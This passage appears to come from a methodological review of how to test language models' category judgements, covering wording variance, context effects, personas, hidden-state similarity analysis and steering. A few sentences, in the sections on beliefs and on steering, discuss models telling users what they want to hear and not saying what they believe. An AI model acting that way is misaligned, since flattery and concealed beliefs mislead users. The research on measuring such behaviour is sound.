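*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate learners' language, describes this design. It points out that agreement between runs under one prompt supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

For a single model, the terms are the mean, the object, the wording, the object-by-wording term and the residual. The wording term does no harm if only differences between objects matter, because it raises or lowers all objects alike. A large object-by-wording term is the real problem, since it means that rewording the question changes which objects the model prefers to call a mop. With w wordings and r repetitions of each, and V for the variance of a term, the reliability of an object's average rating is

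reliability = V(object) / [V(object) + V(object-by-wording)/w + V(residual)/(w × r)]

Suppose the three variances are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 (invented numbers).

| Questions asked about each object | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|
| one wording, 5 times | 0.69 |
| one wording, 100 times | 0.71 |
| five wordings, once each | 0.89 |

Using five different wordings of a question is a better test of whether the answers reflect a stable disposition than repeating one wording a hundred times. An experimenter who ran one wording five times would probably not notice that the answers depended on the wording, because a second set of five runs would correlate with the first at 0.97.

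Models often answer the same way across runs even when a question has no clear answer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 25 models gave advice on social dilemmas, 20 times each. Where people split evenly between two courses of action, a model still gave the same advice in more than 91% of its runs on average. The study tested advice, not categorisation, but a model could just as easily give the same answer every time about whether a borderline item belongs to a category.

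How much wording matters seems to depend on the task. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for reasoning, and argues that the choice of prompt explained little of the variance compared with other sources. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a 62-item political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Answers to the original and reworded items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 in each language with all models pooled, but at only 0.79 for the least consistent combination of model and language. Differences between languages persisted after the rewording, though for some models they changed in size or even direction. A correlation of 0.92 is high enough for ranking many objects, but it gives little assurance about any single object, such as the plastic bags.

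Choosing one good wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 50 prompts that ask models to grade texts and classified the prompts by six properties, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb. None of these properties consistently made different models agree more.

Measuring the effect of wording also takes more than a few versions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies that each used three wordings and 210 items. The reliability estimates were right on average, but the middle 90% ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. An experimenter with three wordings could therefore find near-perfect stability or a serious problem by chance.

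### An irrelevant sentence can change a category judgement

The other studies in this section mostly concern ratings, values or beliefs, but Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested a category judgement in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. They had five open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, choose the pronoun in sentences such as one where a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. Choosing the pronoun means classifying the mechanic as a man or a woman, with only the job as evidence.

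When the models saw each sentence alone, the choices of four of the five correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role seems, which could suggest that these models rely on stereotypes about jobs. Kumar and colleagues then added an opening sentence about the same mechanic and customer, with a pronoun for the customer. "Her car" made all five models more likely to call the mechanic "she", even though the customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's. The correlation with stereotypes remained significant only in Llama 3.1 8B, and only after a masculine pronoun. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun now predicted the choice better than any other feature the researchers measured.

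The effect of a feature weakened, in addition to the change in the overall rate of "she". The weaker effect is the harmful kind of instability for anyone who wants to know which features a model relies on.

Kumar and colleagues go further, arguing that the models often have no fixed preference that the context could shift. A model that sometimes copied the last pronoun would still have such a preference. The researchers used a mathematical test for patterns of answers that fixed preferences could not produce, even if the context shifted them in this way. Depending on the model, between 19% and 52% of sentence pairs showed such a pattern. But a pair counted if it showed the pattern with either order of the two options. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, over 25% of pairs showed it with "he" first and 3% with "she" first. Such a large effect of option order makes it hard to treat the result as a deep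 fact about how the model infers gender.

The task also makes context effects easy to find, because the sentence leaves the right answer open. A context that adds 2 to an answer's score raises that answer's probability from 50% to 88% if the model was undecided, but only from 1% to 7% if it was nearly certain of another answer. An irrelevant sentence could therefore change many answers about waxed cloth but hardly any about a hammer. The models were small and were not compared with people, who may also be influenced by a pronoun they have just read. The newest models have not yet been tested for this effect with ordinary objects.

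An experimenter can easily copy this test by presenting the absorbent and non-absorbent mops alone, after an unrelated sentence, and after a sentence that mentions a different cleaning tool. If absorbency has a similar effect in all three conditions, the claim that the model relies on absorbency has passed a test that the claim about stereotypes failed.

Longer contexts can change a model's opinions and choices as well as its guesses. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave an opinion, for example on banning single-use plastics, and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Their stated opinions and choices both shifted after they debated the topic or read about it. The experiment concerned beliefs rather than categories, and reading about a topic is a good reason to change a belief. Similarly, a long conversation about improvised tools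 could give a model good reason to use "mop" more broadly.

### How much depends on the persona

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) combined five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, with five personas, which are instructions to answer as a certain kind of character. The personas were neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations judged how kind each other's replies were, and a formula turned these judgements into one score per combination. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

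The split comes from this formula:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within each model

The first part is the 21% attributed to the model. The formula attributes the rest to persona, including variance that arises because a persona affects one model differently from another. Suppose model A scores 4 with a neutral persona and 6 with an empathetic one, while model B scores 6 and 4 (invented numbers). Both models average 5, and so do both personas, yet the formula attributes 100% of the variance to persona. Personas on their own could therefore explain at most 79% of the variance.

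The 21% isn't strong evidence for lasting differences between models either. If the 25 scores were shuffled at random among the combinations, the choice of model would still explain about 17% of the variance on average (4/24, because five averages can vary in four independent ways and 25 scores in 24). The 21% would mean more if personas had similar effects on all five models, because chance differences between models could then account for little of the variance. The published split doesn't separate out how similar those effects were.

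An instruction to be empathetic is nearly an instruction to be kind, so it could easily change how much a model values kindness. There is less reason to expect a persona to change which objects a model counts as mops. The expert persona in Sawyer and colleagues' study made the models use basic-level names slightly less often, but the study didn't test whether it changed which objects they accepted as members of a category.

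### Predicting answers to new questions

Another way to test for a disposition is to infer it from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for beliefs about unknown facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or which player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

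They assumed that one number per case, z, lies behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient has the disease. For a yes/no decision,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability of "yes". Each question has its own a, which makes it easier or harder to get a "yes", and its own b, which must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

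The method could carry over to categories if z measured how well an object fits the name "mop". Suppose z is 0.6 for the waxed cloth and b is 2 (invented numbers). A lenient question with a = 1 would get a "yes" 86% of the time, and a strict one with a = −2 would get a "yes" 23% of the time. The most likely answers to the two questions contradict each other, but both follow from the same value of z.

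In the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, beliefs inferred from one kind of question predicted answers to the other kind well. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for decision framings and whole domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, many of which needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was described as a bet. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

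These results support the idea that capable models are more consistent than older work on wording suggests. But they don't identify what a model relies on, because any model that answers sensibly will tend to give higher answers for sicker patients on all 16 questions. A version of the test about mops would need objects that have some of the candidate features but not others, such as waxed cloth and blotting paper.

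Smolin and Wilder also measured how much the answers depend on the reasoning a model happens to write. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two older models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so asking repeatedly after only one of them would miss that half.

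A third approach looks at how a belief fares alongside the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief as

stability = (number of other statements that leave the belief above the threshold) / (number of other statements considered)

The stability of a belief is the share of other statements given which the model still holds it, counting only statements that the model does not reject. A model counts as believing something if the probability it assigns is at or above a threshold. If it believes that a squeegee is a tool, and still does given each of 170 out of 200 other statements, the stability of that belief is 0.85. Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes on the hidden states of 12 models released in 2024 and early 2025. Average stability was typically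 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

They then paired beliefs that the model held equally strongly but differed in stability, and challenged the model on each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small, and the 95% interval excluded zero in the predicted direction in only 11 of the 36. The stability measure is therefore a weak guide to how a particular model will respond when a user disagrees.

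Most of this concerns factual beliefs, but the word definitions include statements of category membership, such as the false claim that a decalogue is an astronomer. Less stable beliefs moved more for the word definitions too, in 10 of the 12 models. But a model's belief that mops are tools may be stable even if its judgments about which of Jane's objects are mops are uncertain.

### Does instability rule out beliefs and desires?

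Philosophers who ask whether models have beliefs and desires have faced the same problem of stability, and their arguments are relevant to what a claim about a disposition can refer to.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. According to *interpretationists*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it's hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call this sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. It also affects the rival view that beliefs are internal states with the right role in guiding behaviour, because a state that guides behaviour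 under one prompt but not the next hardly has that role.

They suggest two possible answers. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is two agents with different goals, each behaving sensibly. This is plausible for different tasks, but much less so for two wordings of one question. If "Is this a mop?" and "Does this count as a mop?" went to different agents, answers to one would be no evidence about answers to the other. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that conversations are not that separate. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after different reasoning about the same case, though less well than answers that followed the same reasoning did.

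The other answer is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying outputs, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. If so, its answers should vary with signs of what the user wants to hear. This explanation fits a model that agrees with whatever the user last called the object. It fits Kumar and colleagues' result much less well, because a pronoun for a customer gives no hint of which pronoun the user would like for the mechanic. Someone could reply that the model took the pronoun as a hint anyway, but if every change of answer can be explained this way, the explanation makes no testable predictions.

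Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training models to be helpful and harmless produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. A model's use of ordinary words may be more stable, because it presumably learns a word like "mop" mainly from the far larger body of text it sees before that training. None of the studies above compares the stability of word use with that of these tendencies.

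### Studying behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede think researchers should study how a model's behaviour varies across contexts. They propose changing the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the conversation so far. Researchers can then learn when a model behaves in a certain way without first settling whether it has beliefs.

One reason they give is that answers from a single context can't show whether a model believes something or only *accepts* it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If a user points at the plastic bags and asks where to store "this mop", a model may go along with the name. If the user then asks whether a guarantee that covers only mops applies to the bags, the same model may deny that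 they are a mop. The first exchange alone would wrongly suggest that the model categorises the bags as a mop.

They concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and regard the slow progress this implies as a virtue. A critic could object that this leaves only a long list of local findings. The variance model partly answers this objection, because an experimenter who samples wordings and contexts from a defined range can estimate how much the answers vary within it. The experimenter can then generalise to untested wordings and contexts in that range, but not to contexts outside it.

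Another difficulty, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, is that there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people. They expect internal states to settle more, because researchers can examine a model's internal states completely. Friedman and Duede reply that internal states are hard to interpret without knowing the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For example, a probe trained to detect what a model takes to be true may instead detect what is widely believed, and researchers could tell only by testing cases where the two differ.

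### Does the disposition belong to the model or to a character?

Murray Shanahan and others have suggested that a chat model is best understood as playing a role. On this view, the same model can play a pedantic lawyer who denies that the plastic bags are a mop and a cheerful neighbour who says they are. Neither answer would be the model's own, so the disposition would belong to the character, or to the prompt that produces it.

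This view explains why personas have large effects on scores for kindness. It also explains why asking a model without a persona doesn't reveal a neutral self, since the helpful assistant is a character too. If this view is right, a claim about "what GPT-4o means by mop" is incomplete without the instructions the model was given.

One reply is that a tendency to play a certain character under certain instructions is itself a disposition of the model. Two models with the same instructions can play the assistant differently, and Kriegmair and Wulff found such differences when they gave ten models identical prompts. A second reply is that different characters may rely on mostly the same concepts. The lawyer and the neighbour can both judge the bags by absorbency and still disagree because one applies a stricter standard. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, they would have the same z for every object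 but different values of a.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by giving the model several personas and measuring the effect of absorbency, structure and history on its category judgements under each. If only the overall rate of "yes" changes, the criteria for applying the word belong to the model, and the persona affects only how readily the model applies it. If the lawyer persona relies on what the maker intended and the neighbour persona on whether the object soaks up water, the two personas use different concepts, and the experimenter has to report them separately.

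## Comparing behaviour with the similarity of internal states

Suppose a model consistently groups mops with sponges and not with rakes. If its hidden state for "mop" is also more similar to the one for "sponge" than to the one for "rake", that is some evidence that the answers reflect something lasting in the model and not just the wording of the question. *Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, measures how closely the pattern of similarities in the answers matches the pattern in the hidden states.

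A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers and an answer is a word, so researchers can't compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis instead measures how similar each pair of words is in the answers and in the hidden states, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both. *Representational geometry* points out that researchers then don't need to work out which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) notes that the method can also compare brain activity with behaviour, or one species with another.

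### A toy case with four words

Take the words "mop", "sponge", "rake" and "shovel" (all the numbers here are invented).

1. Build a similarity matrix from the answers. For each pair, ask the model many times whether the two things are closely related, and record the share of "yes" answers.
2. Build another matrix from the hidden states at one layer. The usual measure is the *cosine*, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the states at layer 15 are (2, 1) for "mop", (1, 0) for "sponge", (1, 2) for "rake" and (0, 1) for "shovel". For "mop" and "rake", the dot product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.80.
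3. Correlate the entries of the two matrices. Only six of the 16 entries count, because every word is identical to itself and each pair appears twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer.

| Pair | Answers | Layer 2 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mop, sponge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| mop, rake | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| mop, shovel | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| sponge, rake | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| sponge, shovel | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
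| rake, shovel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with answers | – | −0.46 | 0.91 |

At layer 2 the closest words are "sponge" and "shovel", which both have six letters and begin with "s", so this layer may mostly represent spelling. Layer 15 matches the answers well, with a correlation of 0.91. But mops and sponges are for cleaning and belong indoors, while rakes and shovels are for gardening and belong outdoors, so either purpose or place could have produced the match.

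### Five thousand nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues applied the method to the forced choices and free associations they had collected from eight open models. In the forced-choice task, a model picked two words related to each noun from each of 313 lists of up to 16 words. Together, the lists contained each of the other 4,999 nouns once. In the free-association task, the model gave five associations for each noun, 126 times.

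Two nouns counted as similar if the model gave similar answers to both. Before comparing the answers, Schiekiera and colleagues reduced the influence of words that a model gives in response to almost anything. The weight of an answer was

ln(its share of the answers to this noun / its share of all answers)

or zero if that was negative. If "bucket" makes up 2% of the answers to "mop" and 0.1% of all answers (invented numbers), its weight is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If "thing" makes up 2% of both, its weight is zero.

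They also subtracted the nouns' average hidden state from each noun's, because hidden states in a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction, which would otherwise make every pair look alike. They then compared each model's hidden states with its answers and with three other sources: FastText, an older set of word vectors; BERT, an early language model from Google; and a consensus, the average similarity of each pair in the hidden states of the other seven models.

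| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | .74 |
| The model's own forced choices | .43 |
| FastText | .20 |
| The model's own free associations | .18 |
| BERT | .11 |

Forced choices reveal a fair amount about the hidden states, considering that they consist only of output words. Still, a correlation of .43 accounts for only about 18% of the variance, and the other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states much better than its own answers did.

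Schiekiera and colleagues also tested whether the answers add information beyond the other models. They used a regression to predict the hidden-state similarity of pairs of nouns that they had left out when fitting it. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained .569 of the variance. Adding the forced choices raised this by .022 on average, and adding the free associations raised it by .002. With both, the total was .587, slightly less than the .591 implied by the gain from forced choices alone. This can happen because an extra predictor can worsen predictions about new words.

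The gain from forced choices was positive in all eight models, but it depended on how the researchers processed the hidden states. When they did not subtract the average state, the gain from forced choices fell to .004 and the gain from free associations disappeared.

### Why forced choice matched better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice mainly to denser data. In forced choice, the roughly 600 answers for each noun were all different words. In free association, the models often repeated themselves and gave only about 22 different words per noun on average. As a result, about 12% of the cells in the forced-choice table were filled, compared with about 0.1% in the free-association table. Compressing the free-association table to fewer dimensions, which reduces the effect of rare answers, improved its match with the hidden states, but compressing the forced-choice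 table made little difference.

The nearest neighbours support this explanation. On average, 20% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its five nearest in the forced choices, and 18% were among its five nearest in the free associations. With the 200 nearest neighbours, the overlap rose to 29% for forced choice but did not rise for free association.

Most random pairs of nouns, such as "mop" and "treaty", are unrelated, and these pairs dominate the overall correlation. Forced choice makes the model pick two of 16 words even when none is closely related, so it provides information about weak relations that free association never captures. A study of what counts as a mop concerns closely related objects such as brooms and squeegees, for which forced choice had only a small advantage.

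The tasks also differed in their instructions and sampling. The models were asked for similar or closely related words in the forced choice, but for whatever came to mind first in free association. "Bark" comes to mind for "dog", for example, but isn't similar to it. The models gave their most probable answer in the forced choice, at least on the first attempt, but sampled their free associations at a temperature of 0.7.

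The results count against the explanation that each task draws on its own version of the hidden states. When Schiekiera and colleagues took the states from the free-association prompt, forced choices still matched them at .46, but free associations matched them at only about .20. A fairer comparison of the tasks would measure the probability of each of the 5,000 nouns as a free association, which would make both tables equally full.

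### Structure that models share

A match between a model's answers and its hidden states can arise from knowledge that nearly all models have, such as that dogs are more like cats than like treaties. A useful control is to compare one model's answers with another model's hidden states. If this match is just as good, the first match is weak evidence about the concepts of the model that gave the answers.

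A classifier could tell the models apart by their forced choices. It used the similarity between a noun's answers and those of 1,000 other nouns, and identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free associations and 12.5% by chance. But these differences may not correspond to anything in the similarity structure of the hidden states. For example, a model that often picks the first option in a list could be easy to recognise for that reason alone.

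Models may also share the broad arrangement of meanings but not the finer distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the hidden states of 16 models for sentences from the web. Across all pairs of sentences, two models' similarity scores correlated at about .53 on average. Among only the closest neighbours, the correlation was about .10. Some drop is expected, since close pairs differ less in their distances and small errors matter more. But a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee agreement about close cases, such as whether a squeegee is a mop.

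### Which layer, and which hidden state?

A word such as "mop" has a different hidden state in every sentence, so researchers have to choose how to extract one. Schiekiera and colleagues tried four ways: from a question about the word's meaning, from each of the two task prompts, and as an average over 50 sentences from the web. Forced choices matched the hidden states best about 30% of the way through the network with the first three methods, and at about 72% with the average. A statement such as "the concept is in the early layers" may therefore reflect the extraction method as much as the model.

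In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) found a similar dependence using probes. They predicted 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early children learn it, from the hidden states of ten models. The final layer was never the best, whichever way they extracted the states. Averaging over sentences gave the most accurate probes, but in Schiekiera and colleagues' study it gave the weakest match with forced choices (.35, compared with .43 to .46 for the other methods). So the hidden states that best predict people's ratings of a word may not be the ones that best match the model's own answers.

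Testing four extraction methods on each layer of a 40-layer model gives 160 correlations, and the highest will be partly due to chance. Choosing the layer and method using one set of words and reporting the correlation for another set avoids this.

### A good match does not identify the deciding feature

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for how mop-like an object's shape is and one for whether it absorbs water. A cotton mop has the state (10, 1) and a waxed mop has the state (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, so they look almost identical in the similarity matrix. But if the rest of the network uses only the second number, the model will categorise the two mops differently because of a feature that barely affects their similarity.

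*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. In a similar comparison using representational similarity analysis, networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

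In the mop example, we can also change the similarities without changing any answer. Multiply the second number by 10, and have the next step of the network divide it by 10 again. The states become (10, 10) and (10, −10), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version of this for networks that compute

output = W₂W₁x

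where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden state, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, leaves the output unchanged but usually alters the similarities between hidden states. The freedom is so great that, in one example, they arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers.

The similarities between internal states must reflect the task in some networks, including those whose output is robust to small random changes in the weights. Robustness to noise in the input does not guarantee this. The proofs cover networks far simpler than a language model, although simulations of more complex networks gave similar results.

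Overall similarity scores can also hide large differences between dimensions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a correlation of .55 between an image network's similarities and people's, but agreement on individual dimensions ranged from about .80 downwards. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows in a simulation that variation shared by two systems but unrelated to the task can outweigh task-relevant variation. Its alternative measure compares only the dimensions relevant to the decision.

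An experimenter can make the analysis more specific by building a similarity matrix for each hypothesis. In an absorbency matrix, two objects are similar if both absorb water or neither does, whatever their shape. The experimenter must choose objects whose absorbency and shape don't always go together, but irrelevant features can still interfere. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that correlated but irrelevant features made representational similarity analysis much worse at picking the right explanation in simulations where the response depended directly on the features.

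### One digit or two

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested a specific hypothesis of this kind. In people, *categorical perception* means that two stimuli are easier to tell apart if they fall into different categories, even when the physical difference is the same. Cacioli tested whether something similar happens between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a second digit. The study compared the hidden states of six open models, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, with two predictions for the numbers from 4 to 20:

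without a boundary: distance = |ln x − ln y|

with a boundary: distance = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

Without a boundary, 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart, about the same as 10 and 11. With a boundary between 9 and 10, those two numbers are 1.11 apart. The version with the boundary matched the hidden states better at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. The gain was much larger for a boundary between 99 and 100, ranging from .162 to .476. A false boundary at 15 made the match worse, but one at 150 improved it by up to .042, more than some models gained from the boundary at 10.

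Cacioli then gave the models two forced-choice tasks. In *identification*, a model had to classify a number as having one digit or two. In *discrimination*, it had to choose the larger of two numbers. Four of the models got at least 99.9% of the comparisons right, so the boundary could hardly improve accuracy. Cacioli therefore measured confidence, the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, for pairs with matching distances.

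| Model | Gain from a boundary at 10 | Identification | More confident across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .063 | switches at 10 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .035 | switches at 11 to 12 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | .023 | never switches | yes |
| Mistral 7B | .060 | never switches | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | .087 | never switches | no |
| Llama 3 8B base | .032 | uninformative | yes |

Hidden states and both kinds of answer agree in Gemma and, roughly, in Qwen. In Llama and Mistral, the boundary appears in the hidden states and in confidence but not in identification. Phi has the largest gain in the hidden states but shows no sign of the boundary in either task. Cacioli concludes that a model's internal structure can contain a category boundary that the model cannot report.

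Several of these failures have simpler explanations. Phi was also at chance when asked which number was larger, so it may have been unable to handle the format. Mistral mostly chose by the position of the options, and the base model had no training in answering such questions. Llama's failure is the hardest to explain this way, because it handled comparisons in a similar format almost perfectly. Its identification answers varied with the number but never crossed 50%, which could mean that it distinguished the numbers but had a strong bias towards one answer. Asking "How many digits does 12 have?" as an open question would help settle this.

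A simple shortcut could also explain the greater confidence across the boundary. A two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number, so a model could compare the numbers by counting their digits. A model that did this would be more confident about 9 and 12 than about two equally distant numbers with the same number of digits.

A jump in the hidden states between "9" and "10" also need not reflect a concept of two-digit numbers. The two differ in length as text, and most of these models split "10" into two tokens. Llama 3 uses one token for each and still shows the jump, so the token count can't be the whole explanation. Cacioli found no jump between cold and hot temperatures, and concludes that the way numbers are written is enough to produce a jump. But the study put the boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C, and that boundary is vague, so this is a weak test of whether meaning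 alone can produce a jump. Similarly, in the mop stories, the states for "waxed cloth" and "thick cloth" might be close only because both phrases contain "cloth".

Cacioli also altered the hidden states of the Llama chat model along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5, but by no more than 0.06 at the three middle and late layers tested, even though the hidden states there matched the boundary prediction best.

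### When hidden states and answers part

Small models can have hidden states that resemble people's judgements even when their answers don't. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. They derived one set of choices from the hidden states, by picking the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third, and got another by asking the chat models directly. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, the choices derived from the best layer matched the majority human choice on 80% of the questions. The model's own answers matched it on only 44%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. For the 7-billion-parameter version, both figures were 79%.

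The hidden states and the answers can agree with people equally often and still differ from each other. If each differs from people on 21% of the questions, they could differ from each other on up to 42%. When comparing "meow" and "rat", most people said that "meow" is closer to "cat", but the hidden states of every model without chat training favoured "rat".

Behaviour and internal states can also differ in direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on the hidden states separated the two categories well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in reverse, favouring "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot explain the reversal, because it would affect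 all the texts alike.

The training made these answers worse on average, but it improved judgements of whether negated statements were true. Probes could detect the truth of these statements almost perfectly from every model's hidden states, but several models used that information in their answers only after the training. A model whose hidden states differ clearly between absorbent and non-absorbent mops may therefore use absorbency when applying the word "mop", ignore it, or even apply the word more readily to the non-absorbent ones.

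## Testing whether an internal feature causes the category judgement

A model's answers may not depend on information that a probe can read from its hidden states, as the results for the middle and late layers in Cacioli's study suggest. Researchers can test whether the answers depend on an internal feature by intervening to change it, but a large enough change can affect the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that feature.

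### Why steering is not enough

In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

new state = old state + α × direction

An experimenter might obtain the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for descriptions of hammers from the average for descriptions of mops. If adding α times this direction to the hidden state for a hammer description makes the model call the hammer a mop, the direction can control which word the model uses. But the experimenter can make α as large as they like. Suppose mops typically score 8 along this direction, hammers score 2, and no description scores above 12 (invented numbers). Steering a hammer description to a score of 50 creates a hidden state that no description produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways that play no part when the model reads about mops.

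Steering can also act on the format of an answer instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four open models on questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They derived the directions from questions in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. With this lettering, steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63 on average. When they changed the lettering so that A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the same directions still raised the relative score of the originally intended letter by 3.00, but lowered that of the intended meaning by 0.33.

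The result depended on the task. On questions about whether actions are bad, okay or good, steering followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. An experimenter who derives a "mop" direction from lists in which "mop" is always option A should therefore test it on lists with different letter assignments before concluding that it represents "mop".

Steering that works on forced choices may also fail on free answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared the two for several kinds of behaviour. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steering worked in free answers too. The average score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steering against sycophancy and 2.77 when steering towards it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

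### Four claims about an internal feature

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) distinguish four claims that researchers often conflate. The table applies them to an internal feature for absorbency.

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The internal feature differs between absorbent and non-absorbent objects. | Check that it still does on new objects. |
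| Control | Changing the internal feature changes the answer. | Steer, and report how far the new value lies from natural ones. |
| Sufficiency | Its natural values can reproduce the difference in the answers. | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on it. | Removal or downstream rescue |

A natural value is one that the internal feature has when the model processes ordinary inputs. The last two claims are about what happens in the model when nobody interferes with it, so Che and Li test them only with natural values.

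Suppose a model answers yes to "Is this a mop?" for 90% of intact objects and 30% of altered ones (the numbers in this example are invented). The difference of 0.60 is the *natural contrast*, which the internal feature is supposed to explain.

In *installation*, the model reads about an altered object, but the experimenter sets the internal feature to its value for the matching intact object. If this raises the rate of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.48,

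installation = (rate after installing − altered rate) / (intact rate − altered rate) = (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.30

In *removal*, the model reads about an intact object, and the experimenter gives the internal feature its value for the altered one. If the rate falls from 0.90 to 0.45,

removal = (intact rate − rate after removing) / (intact rate − altered rate) = (0.90 − 0.45)/0.60 = 0.75

*Downstream rescue* takes two steps. The experimenter first makes a change in an earlier layer that affects both the internal feature and the answer. With that change still in place, they restore the internal feature to its natural value in the later layer. If the early change lowers the rate for intact objects from 0.90 to 0.50, and restoring the internal feature brings it back to 0.70,

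rescue = (rate after restoring − rate with the early change) / (intact rate − rate with the early change) = (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

Half of the effect of the early change therefore passed through the internal feature. Che and Li use the installation fraction to measure how sufficient the feature is, and the larger of the removal and rescue fractions to measure how strongly the model uses it. Here sufficiency is 0.30 and use is 0.75, so the model's answers depend heavily on the feature, but installing its natural value isn't enough to make the model categorise most altered objects as mops.

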